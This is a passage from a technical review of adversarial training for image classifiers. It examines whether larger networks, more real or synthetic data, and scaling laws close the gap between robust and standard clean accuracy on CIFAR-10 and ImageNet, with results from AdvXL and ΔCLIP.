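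| Paper | Extra images | Smaller network | WRN-70-16 | Clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | none | 85.64 / 56.82, WRN-34-20 | 85.29 / 57.14 | −0.35 |
| *LAS-AT* | none | 84.98 / 56.26, WRN-34-10 | 85.66 / 57.61 | +0.68 |
| *Reconcilable* | 1 million synthetic | 88.61 / 61.04, WRN-28-10 | 89.01 / 63.35 | +0.40 |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 1 million synthetic | 87.33 / 60.73, WRN-28-10 | 88.54 / 64.20 | +1.21 |
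| *Generated Data* | 100 million synthetic | 87.50 / 63.38, WRN-28-10 | 88.74 / 66.10 | +1.24 |
| Gowal and colleagues | real | 89.48 / 62.76, WRN-28-10 | 91.10 / 65.87 | +1.62 |

The two comparisons from Gowal and colleagues increase model size by very different amounts, so they are weak evidence that size helps clean accuracy only when data are plentiful. One goes from a WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters, to a WRN-70-16, with 267 million, more than seven times as many. The other starts from a WRN-34-20, which is already about two thirds the size of the WRN-70-16, so there was much less room for improvement. The 0.35-point drop in that comparison is also about one standard error at this level of accuracy.

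*LAS-AT* is a fairer comparison, since a WRN-70-16 has nearly six times as many parameters as a WRN-34-10. Its clean-accuracy gain of 0.68 points without extra data is smaller than three of the four gains with extra data and larger than the fourth. Robust accuracy improved more consistently, by 1.4 points in *LAS-AT* and by 2.3 to 3.5 points in the four pairs with extra data.

Even without extra data, a larger network improves clean accuracy when the starting network is small. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a WRN-34-10 raised clean accuracy from 80.24% to 85.32% with the oracle-aligned method of Addepalli and colleagues, and from 85.71% to 88.71% in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022). Together with Wu and colleagues' results, this suggests that the original 50,000 images are enough for a medium-sized network to benefit from its size, but that a very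 large one needs more.

In at least one exception, a larger model gained robustness but almost no clean accuracy. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports 87.35% clean accuracy for a PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images, only 0.15 points below the much larger WRN-28-10. The WRN-28-10's robust accuracy was 4.9 points higher.

The XCiT transformers from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) also had extra data, because they were pretrained on ImageNet before training on CIFAR-10. The small, medium and large versions have 26, 46 and 104 million parameters. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with size, from 90.06% to 91.30% and 91.73%, and robust accuracy rises from 56.14% to 57.27% and 57.58%. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues list clean accuracies of 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%, so the large model is no more accurate than the medium one, although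 it is 2.4 points more robust.

These leaderboard results show that larger robust models are often more accurate, but not that the gap between robust and standard accuracy is smaller, because there are no standard networks trained on the same data at each size. The gap probably does shrink for the pair with the largest gain, 1.62 points. A standard WRN-28-10 has about 96.0% accuracy, so a standard WRN-70-16 would need 97.6% to match that gain, which means eliminating 40% of the smaller network's errors. It would need only 96.4% to match the 0.40-point gain from *Reconcilable*, so that result is weak evidence about the gap.

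### A theoretical lower bound on size

Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function's output changes with its input. If the constant is small, a small perturbation cannot change the output much.

Suppose that a model with p parameters learns from n examples in d dimensions, and that the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the model's mean squared training error is below σ² by an amount τ, it has partly memorised the noise. Its Lipschitz constant must then satisfy, up to logarithmic factors,

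$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with n and d takes about nd.

The proof begins with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. If L is small, the function has nearly the same value on most inputs from the high-dimensional distributions that the theorem covers, so its chance of fitting n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

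The required size grows with the number of examples, which is consistent with large networks benefiting more from extra data. However, the theorem concerns training error and does not directly address clean accuracy on new images. A small network can avoid the bound if training stops before it fits the noise, and it might still classify new images well. Having nd parameters also does not guarantee that training will find a smooth solution. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved that for some bounded data, no function of any size can fit the noisy labels smoothly once n grows faster than exponentially with d.

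Bubeck and Sellke also made rough estimates, which they call highly speculative, of how many parameters a robust network needs. For MNIST, they assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of the 784 pixels, since real digits fill a small part of the space of possible images. This gives 1 to 10 million parameters, compared with the 0.2 to 3 million at which Mądry's networks became robust. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion, about a hundred times the size of the robust networks of the time. The one-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues later trained is well below that range.

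## Does more training data close the gap?

More training data narrows the clean-accuracy gap but has not closed it on CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255. In the best-matched comparison, training on eleven times as many images cut the gap from 11.5 to 6.7 percentage points. The same extra images may close the gap at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. The extra images can be real or synthetic and do not need human labels.

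### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, constructed a problem in which one example is enough for an accurate classifier but a robust one needs many. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input has d features:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \lVert\theta^*\rVert_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma = c\,d^{1/4}.$$

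Each class is a cloud of points around a centre, θ* or −θ*. The centre's features have a typical size of 1, which is much smaller than the noise in a single feature when d is large.

A learner with one labelled example can multiply the example's features by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The signal adds up across thousands of features while the noise mostly cancels, so the classifier gets at most 1% of new inputs wrong if c is small enough.

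The same classifier is easy to attack, because its weights consist mostly of noise. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. That sum is roughly dσ, while a typical score is d, so the attack succeeds once εσ exceeds about 1. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. Resisting the attack therefore takes roughly

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\sqrt n} < 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

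Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for robustness with budgets up to ¼. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method does little better under attack than guessing. Quadrupling the number of features thus roughly doubles the examples needed for robustness, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

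The proof of the lower bound relies on the fact that, after a few noisy examples, a learner's best estimate of θ*, which defines the class centres, is small in every feature. Because the estimate is within the attacker's budget, the attacker can shift each input by that amount towards the other class. Inputs from the two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only the training examples.

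The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second problem, every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any attack that changes features by less than 1, so a single example is again enough to produce a robust classifier. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed to train a robust MNIST network. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

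These theorems show that a dataset can be large enough for standard training but too small for robust training. They do not prove that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because they are only about the number of examples needed for robust accuracy. In the Gaussian problem, averaging enough examples gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. In the regression example of Raghunathan and colleagues, however, a learner with too little data made larger errors on ordinary inputs after fitting perturbed ones.

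### Training on parts of CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this link by training WRN-40-2 networks on seven subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images to the full 50,000. The earlier *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) had run the experiment at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. In both papers, the clean-accuracy gap shrank as the training set grew. Both plot the gaps for the smaller subsets, and the 2020 paper also gives exact figures for the full dataset.

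| Training budget | Standard training | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63% | 94.15% | 0.48 points |
| 2/255 | 94.63% | 92.69% | 1.94 points |

The 2019 paper extrapolated the trend and concluded that more data should eliminate the gap on CIFAR-10. The trend is weak evidence for this. As with larger networks, the gap in points can shrink because both kinds of network make fewer errors. At 2/255, adversarial training raises the error rate from 5.37% to 7.31%, an increase of 36%. If more data halved both rates, the gap would fall to 0.97 points, but adversarial training would still raise the error rate by 36%. A shrinking gap may also level off above zero, and a 40-fold range of dataset sizes is too narrow to rule that out.

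Raghunathan and colleagues also tested only small budgets. They used a small network to save computation, and it could fit the attacked training images only at low budgets, so the experiment provides little evidence about 8/255. In the 2020 version, half of the training loss came from clean images, which may itself have reduced the gap.

The 2019 paper found that with only 100 training images, a five-hundredth of CIFAR-10's training set, adversarial training could give slightly *higher* clean accuracy than standard training. The gap therefore seems to grow with the dataset at first and shrink later.

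On MNIST, by contrast, the network adversarially trained at a budget of 0.3 made fewer clean errors than the standard one when data was scarce, and about as many with the full dataset. Tsipras and colleagues had measured a drop in clean accuracy on the full dataset at this budget. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute that drop to training that had not converged, and report that a different random initialisation removed it without lowering robust accuracy. The full 60,000 images may therefore be enough to close the gap on MNIST.

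### Unlabelled images and robust self-training

Collecting images is cheap compared with labelling them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, therefore let a classifier supply the missing labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled images. These are called pseudo-labels.
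3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, treating the pseudo-labels as correct.

The first network does not have to be robust, because it labels only unaltered images. Carmon and colleagues used a WRN-28-10 with 96.0% clean accuracy.

The Gaussian problem shows why a few wrong pseudo-labels do little harm. If a third of them are wrong and the learner averages the inputs after multiplying each by its pseudo-label, the correct two thirds contribute ⅔θ* and the wrong third contributes −⅓θ*. The sum, ⅓θ*, is shorter than θ* but points the same way, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on direction. Adding more unlabelled inputs averages out the noise. Carmon and colleagues proved that in this problem, given enough unlabelled inputs, a robust classifier needs no more labels than an accurate one.

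"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" took extra training images for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection shows none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the paper trained a network to separate those classes from everything else. After removing near-copies of test images, the paper kept the 50,000 most confident matches for each class, 500,000 in all. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed something else.

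They then trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES at 8/255, filling half of each batch with pseudo-labelled images. It reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against it. Without the extra images, the same architecture reached 84.5% and 54.1%, so the gain in clean accuracy did not require giving up robustness. RobustBench lists the model trained with the extra images at 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack.

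Overfitting accounts for some of the difference. When Carmon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy began to fall late in training while clean accuracy was still rising, so keeping the network robust meant stopping early and giving up some clean accuracy. A run without early stopping, under somewhat different settings, ended with 85.8% clean and 50.8% robust accuracy. With the extra images, robust accuracy did not fall late in training.

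Replacing pseudo-labels with true labels improves accuracy only slightly. The house-number dataset SVHN has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled, so Carmon and colleagues could hide the extra labels and compare pseudo-labels with the true ones. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, training on the main images alone gave 94.7% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under attack. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%, while adding them with true labels gave 97.5% and 86.4%.

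Dropping the pseudo-labels altogether is much worse. Training for stability on more images does not by itself recover clean accuracy. When Carmon and colleagues used the 500,000 images only to penalise predictions that changed under attack, clean accuracy was 83.2%, below the 84.5% of the network trained without extra images.

The benefit of extra images depends on both their number and their relevance. A random 100,000 of the extra images gave about half the benefit of all 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues did not retune the training for each size. With a smaller network, images drawn at random from the whole web collection brought almost no benefit, while a set with 80% selected images did nearly as well as the full selection.

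### Giving the standard network the same images

For a fair comparison with the robust network, Carmon and colleagues trained the standard network on the same data, including the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images.

| WRN-28-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.0% | 96.4% | 0.4 points |
| TRADES at 8/255 | 84.5% | 89.7% | 5.2 points |
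| Gap | 11.5 points | 6.7 points | |

The extra images helped the adversarially trained network thirteen times as much as the standard one. This comparison is better evidence than the subset experiment that a shortage of data causes part of the gap, because it uses the standard budget and a larger network. However, the 0.4-point gain may understate how much half a million correctly labelled images would help standard training, since the pseudo-labels came from a network that was only 96.0% accurate.

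The same figures suggest that data alone would close the gap slowly. Going from 50,000 to 550,000 images multiplied the gap by 0.58. If every further elevenfold increase did the same, reducing the gap to one point would take about 2.5 billion images. Two data points cannot establish that pattern, and a larger network or better training might change the rate, but the calculation shows how far beyond the available data the 2019 extrapolation has to extend.

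Raghunathan and colleagues combined robust self-training with PGD training instead of TRADES. At 8/255, their WRN-28-10 had 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% accuracy under PGD. Its clean accuracy was 4.6 points below that of a standard network trained with the same extra images. Without extra images, the gap between the two networks of Mądry and colleagues was 7.9 points. Some of this improvement may not come from the extra data, because Raghunathan and colleagues again gave clean images half the weight in the loss, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images.

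The gap disappeared at small perturbation budgets. With robust self-training, the WRN-40-2 had 95.58% clean accuracy at 1/255 and 95.15% at 2/255, compared with 94.63% for the standard network. Its robust accuracy was also 3.2 and 5.6 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training. The standard WRN-40-2 was trained without the extra images. If they had raised its accuracy by 0.4 points, as they did for the WRN-28-10, it would have reached about 95.0%, no better than either robust network.

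The pattern held when Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the labelled set to as few as 5,000 images. Robust self-training still beat standard training on clean images, and its advantage over ordinary adversarial training was about three times as large as with the full dataset. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works with few labels, because the network that selected the 500,000 extra images was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The experiment therefore indirectly used labels it was meant to exclude.

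### Generated images

A generative model learns from a collection of images to produce similar ones. Diffusion models, the usual kind in this research, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. Each image's label can come from the generator, if the user requests a particular class, or from a standard classifier, as in robust self-training. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual on a mixture of real and generated images. For example, *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) used equal numbers of both in each batch, so training took only twice as long as with real images alone, regardless of how many synthetic images there were.

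In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained their generators only on the original training set. The generated images help even though they contain no new observations of frogs or trucks, because a generator has built-in assumptions about how images vary that let it fill in some of the space between the training images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposes a similar explanation. Gowal and colleagues also found that random images that look like nothing real can improve robustness, so realism doesn't fully explain the gain in robust accuracy.

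RobustBench makes it possible to compare sources of data for one architecture. Each row is a WRN-70-16 trained for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Extra training images | Paper | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *Uncovering the Limits* (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real | *Uncovering the Limits* (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Real | *Fixing Data Augmentation* (2021) | 92.23% | 66.56% |
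| 1 million synthetic | *Fixing Data Augmentation* (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows make the best comparison because they come from the same paper. Extra real images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. The networks in the second and third rows both had extra real images, so the 1.1-point rise between them likely came from the stronger image augmentation in *Fixing Data Augmentation*, which included a technique called CutMix.

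In 2021, adding synthetic images to the training data gave lower clean accuracy than adding real ones. In *Fixing Data Augmentation*, the network trained with a million synthetic images was 3.7 points less accurate on clean images than the one trained with added real images, but only 2.4 points lower in robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues used a hundred times as many synthetic images and matched the robust accuracy that real images had given in 2020, but clean accuracy was still 2.4 points lower.

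Two years later, training on half as many generated images gave clean accuracy 4.5 points higher. The main change was the generator, a newer type of diffusion model called EDM. An experiment in *Better Diffusion Models* supports the view that image quality matters. Replacing an older sampling procedure with EDM's, while keeping generation time the same, made the generated images statistically closer to real ones and raised both clean and robust accuracy.

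The two papers also used separate training recipes, so it is unclear how much of the 4.5 points comes from better images. Recipes can differ in the proportion of real images and in how generated images are filtered. *Better Diffusion Models* used 30% real and 70% generated images in each epoch, according to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which found the same ratio best in its own work on provable robustness. For its one-million-image set, *Better Diffusion Models* generated five million images and kept the fifth that a trained classifier labelled most confidently. *Raising the Bar* chose its million at random to avoid any bias from that classifier.

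Another pair of RobustBench entries suggests that extra data helps substantially even when the training method stays the same. Both models use the decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss. A WRN-34-10 trained without extra images has 85.31% clean accuracy, while a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.16%. The second network is smaller, so its size cannot explain the 6.9-point advantage.

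None of these synthetic-data results includes the control that Carmon and colleagues provided. The best robust WRN-70-16 in the table is 2.75 points below the 96.0% of a standard WRN-28-10. The true gap is probably larger, because a standard WRN-70-16 trained on the same data would likely exceed 96.0%.

### When more data widens the gap

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved that more data can make an adversarially trained model less accurate on new inputs. In the problems they studied, more data always helps against a weak attacker but hurts against a strong one, except perhaps when the training set first starts to grow. Against an attacker of intermediate strength, the test loss can fall, rise and then fall again as the training set grows.

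A one-feature example shows how more training data can lower clean accuracy. The feature's value is the label, +1 or −1, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the attacker can shift that value by up to 1.2. The learner multiplies each training value by its label and takes the average. If the average is larger than 1.2 in magnitude, the feature seems strong enough to survive an attack, so the learner uses it. Otherwise, it ignores the feature and guesses.

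The true average is 1, so the robust learner's only useful feature is too weak to rely on. With a single training example, noise often hides this, and the learner uses the feature in the right direction 42% of the time. With 100 examples, noise rarely hides it, and the learner uses the feature in the right direction only 2% of the time. Its expected clean accuracy therefore falls from 64% to 51%. A standard learner, which always uses the feature, improves from 73% to 84%, so the gap grows from 9 to 33 points.

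The same effect occurs in a milder form in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues study. With unlimited data, adversarial training discards every weak feature, which leaves a permanent gap of about five points.

Raghunathan and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues confirmed their predictions only on simulated data, but the weak-attacker case resembles the results on CIFAR-10. With a weak attacker, the gap first widens, because standard training benefits sooner from new examples, and then closes. In the subset experiments, adversarial training had a slight advantage at 100 images, after which a gap opened and then shrank at larger sizes.

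At 8/255, the attacker may be strong for some images and weak for others. Bartoldson and colleagues found in their labelling study that attacks of this size made about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images unrecognisable or turned them into something else. For images like these, more data could teach a network that the features it needs are unreliable, as in the one-feature problem. If so, part of the gap at 8/255 would remain no matter how much training data was added.

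## What remains of the gap when models and data are scaled up together?

Training larger models on more data raises both clean and robust accuracy, but a gap in clean accuracy remains in the closest available comparisons with standard models. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is about two points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary WideResNet trained on far less data. On ImageNet, the gap is seven points for ΔCLIP, a robust model trained on more than a billion web images, though roughly two of those points probably come from shorter training. On both datasets, scaling has improved robust accuracy more than clean accuracy.

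### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Almost every image was used only once in each run, so longer runs used more images.

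The images came from seven generator settings and varied in quality, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. It ranged from 1.65 for the best set to 35.5 for the worst.

With their fitted values, the main formula for a network with N parameters, D training images and an FID of F is

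$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third doesn't change with the size of either, but better images can lower it. For the largest network and dataset, with images from the best generator, the terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, for a total loss of 0.73. Further scaling of the network and dataset therefore cannot remove most of the loss.

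The small exponents also mean that both terms shrink slowly with scale. Halving the first takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Under the formula, parameters and images should grow at nearly the same rate to make the best use of a given amount of computation. By that standard, the previous best CIFAR-10 network was too large for the number of images it was trained on.

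A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy, measured with a 40-step PGD attack that gives results about a point above AutoAttack's:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

A loss of 0.73 corresponds to 71% robust accuracy. With unlimited parameters and images from the best generator, the loss falls to 0.56 and robust accuracy levels off at about 84%. The plateau near 90% also requires perfect synthetic images, which lower the minimum loss to 0.48. Matching the people in the labelling study, who were also about 90% accurate, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

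The formula did well on two image sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it, but the plateau lies far beyond any run they made. The plateau also depends on the formula's shape. An alternative formula that they fitted to all seven image sets has a floor of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into 87%. The match with human accuracy is suggestive, but the three-point difference between two reasonable formulas makes it less striking.

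### Why the law does not forecast clean accuracy

The loss in these formulas is the TRADES loss, which adds the loss on clean images to five times a penalty for predictions that change under attack. One network could have a total loss of 0.48 with a clean loss of 0.08 and a penalty of 0.08, while another could have the same total with a clean loss of 0.28 and a penalty of 0.04. On clean images, the first would typically give the correct label a probability of 92%, and the second 76%. The law predicts only the total, so it can't be used to tell these two networks apart.

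Clean accuracy cannot be lower than robust accuracy, because an attacker may leave an image unchanged, so the 90% plateau in robust accuracy is also a lower limit on clean accuracy. That limit doesn't help forecast clean accuracy, because current robust networks already exceed 93% on clean images. Forecasting the clean-accuracy gap would require separate scaling laws for clean accuracy under adversarial and standard training, and Bartoldson and colleagues fitted neither.

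They do report clean accuracy for the networks they trained after consulting the scaling laws. The table compares these networks with the previous best, the WRN-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models*.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, previous best | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Network trained only on synthetic images | not stated | 93.27% | 71.7% |
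| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WRN-82-8 used the same training computation as the previous best network and less than a third of the parameters. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher, and its clean accuracy was nearly the same. The WRN-94-16 used more computation and gained 3.02 points of robust accuracy but only 0.43 points of clean accuracy.

A network with 93% clean accuracy has fewer errors left to remove, but this explains only part of the difference. The WRN-94-16 made 10% fewer errors under attack than the previous best and 6% fewer on clean images. Compared with a standard WRN-28-10 with 96.0% accuracy, the additional training reduced the clean-accuracy gap from 2.75 points to 2.32. Every run used a penalty weight of five, and a smaller weight might have changed the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

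### AdvXL's two-stage training

Scaling adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the algorithm must construct an attack for every image it uses. In the CIFAR-10 runs, which used ten attack steps, each training step took about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. AdvXL, which Wang and colleagues built for ImageNet, reduces the compute needed by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks.

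The first stage trains a vision transformer on images shrunk to 112×112 or 84×84 pixels and attacked with one or two PGD steps. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter as many patches to process. The second stage is much shorter and uses 224×224 images with three attack steps. In an ImageNet test with ViT-B/16, pretraining on the smaller images cut computation by 75%. Clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 54.5% to 52.5%.

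The second stage is essential, because without it the network pretrained on small images had only 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that training their largest models on full-size images with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses a method from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers, and another, the text encoder, does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. Wang and colleagues kept an already trained text encoder fixed and trained the image encoder to match attacked images to the right captions.

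### Scaling model, data and training time on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues varied the network size, the dataset and the training length, sometimes separately and sometimes together. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are web collections of 400 million and about 1.3 billion captioned images. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are successively larger transformers. Every run also used ordinary ImageNet.

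| Network | Added data | Images seen in first stage | Computation (first row = 1) | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
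| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

More varied data helped even when the network saw the same number of images. Adding ImageNet-21K to the ViT-L/16's training raised clean accuracy by 1.0 points and robust accuracy by 1.4. Tripling the length of the first stage then raised clean accuracy by another 1.4 points and robust accuracy by another 2.2.

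Replacing ViT-L/16 with ViT-H/14 raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points on ImageNet alone and by 1.8 points with ImageNet-21K. Robust accuracy rose by 0.2 points on ImageNet alone and by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K, so the larger network was noticeably more robust only when trained with the extra data. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the two models' runs also differed in attack steps and, with ImageNet-21K, in image size.

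Results at a small scale did not always predict results at a larger one. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B had higher clean accuracy (73.9%) and robust accuracy (54.2%) than ViT-B/16. With LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L by 2.6 points on clean images and 3.7 under attack.

For the final models, Wang and colleagues added a short training stage with 336×336 images. The largest, a ViT-g/14 with one billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous best, a Swin-L, had 78.9% and 59.6%, so AdvXL gained 5.0 points of clean accuracy and 11.4 of robust accuracy, with about 12 times the computation. Increasing the model size from ViT-H/14 to ViT-g/14 raised robust accuracy from 69.8% to 71.0% but left clean accuracy at 83.9%.

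### AdvXL and standard models

AdvXL is the first model in this comparison to beat a typical published ImageNet classifier on clean images. The median standard model in Bunzel's collection has 82.6% accuracy, and none of the collection's robust models reaches that level. AdvXL is still 7.1 points behind the best standard model, CoCa, which has 91.0% accuracy. As on CIFAR-10, neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy.

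In *CLIPA-v2*, a closer reference, Li, Wang and Xie (2023) gave a ViT-H/14 standard training on DataComp-1B, also starting with small images and finishing with larger ones. It reached 81.8% on ImageNet. The same researchers report 83.0% for a ViT-G/14, a larger architecture than AdvXL's ViT-g/14, in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023). AdvXL's 83.9% is higher than both, which might suggest that adversarial training at this scale no longer lowers clean accuracy.

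That conclusion would be wrong, because the standard models were tested "zero-shot", without any training on ImageNet's labels. A zero-shot classifier turns each class name into a short caption, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the caption that best matches the image. AdvXL, by contrast, was trained on ImageNet as well as DataComp-1B, according to Wang and colleagues' code repository.

Training on ImageNet's labels can raise clean accuracy by several points. TeCoA fine-tunes an existing CLIP model on adversarially attacked ImageNet images. With an attack budget of 2/255, it still raised the clean accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP-L/14 from 75.5% to 80.1%, removing 19% of the model's errors.

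If fine-tuning removed the same share of the standard ViT-H/14's errors, its accuracy would rise from 81.8% to 85.2%. If it added the same 4.6 points, accuracy would be 86.4%. AdvXL would then be 1.3 to 2.5 points behind. These estimates are rough and probably too low, since fine-tuning on clean images should raise clean accuracy more than adversarial fine-tuning does. To settle the question, researchers would need to fine-tune the standard ViT-H/14 on ImageNet with AdvXL's recipe but without the attacks.

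### ΔCLIP and the claim of little or no cost

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP from the start. Their model, ΔCLIP, has a ViT-H/14 image encoder trained on DataComp-1B in three stages. It processed 5.12 billion images at 112×112 pixels, then 512 million at 224×224 and 128 million at 336×336. The attacks used two, three and four steps in the successive stages, with a budget of 4/255 in the first two and 8/255 in the last.

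ΔCLIP has 74.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 1.8 points below OpenAI's CLIP-L/14-336. Under adversarial attack at 4/255, it keeps 60.0% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images, while the OpenAI model falls to zero. *Double Visual Defense* says its models achieve this robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance".

The OpenAI model is a weak reference for that claim because it is smaller and was trained on a different, private dataset. The standard ViT-H/14 from *CLIPA-v2* is a better reference because it has the same architecture, final image size and source of images as ΔCLIP, and both are zero-shot. The table compares all three models on clean images. The first six rows give classification accuracy, and the last four measure how often a model finds the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image.

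| Test | OpenAI CLIP-L/14-336 | ΔCLIP-H/14 | Standard H/14 | ΔCLIP's gap to standard H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | 81.8% | 7.0 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (a newer test set) | 70.9% | 66.7% | 75.6% | 8.9 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 77.5% | 46.1% | 82.7% | 36.6 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 89.1% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 3.1 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 71.7% | 63.3% | 77.4% | 14.1 |
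| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 68.3% | 72.8% | 4.5 |
| COCO, finding images | 37.1% | 49.2% | 49.2% | 0.0 |
| COCO, finding captions | 58.0% | 68.4% | 67.2% | −1.2 |
| Flickr30k, finding images | 67.3% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 0.8 |
| Flickr30k, finding captions | 87.4% | 90.7% | 90.3% | −0.4 |

The loss in clean accuracy on ImageNet is seven points instead of 1.8, and the standard H/14 scores higher on all six classification tests. The claim holds up better for retrieval, where the two H/14 models are about equal. But half of ΔCLIP's captions were synthetic, which *Double Visual Defense* added for "richer language supervision", so better captions may be offsetting some of the loss there.

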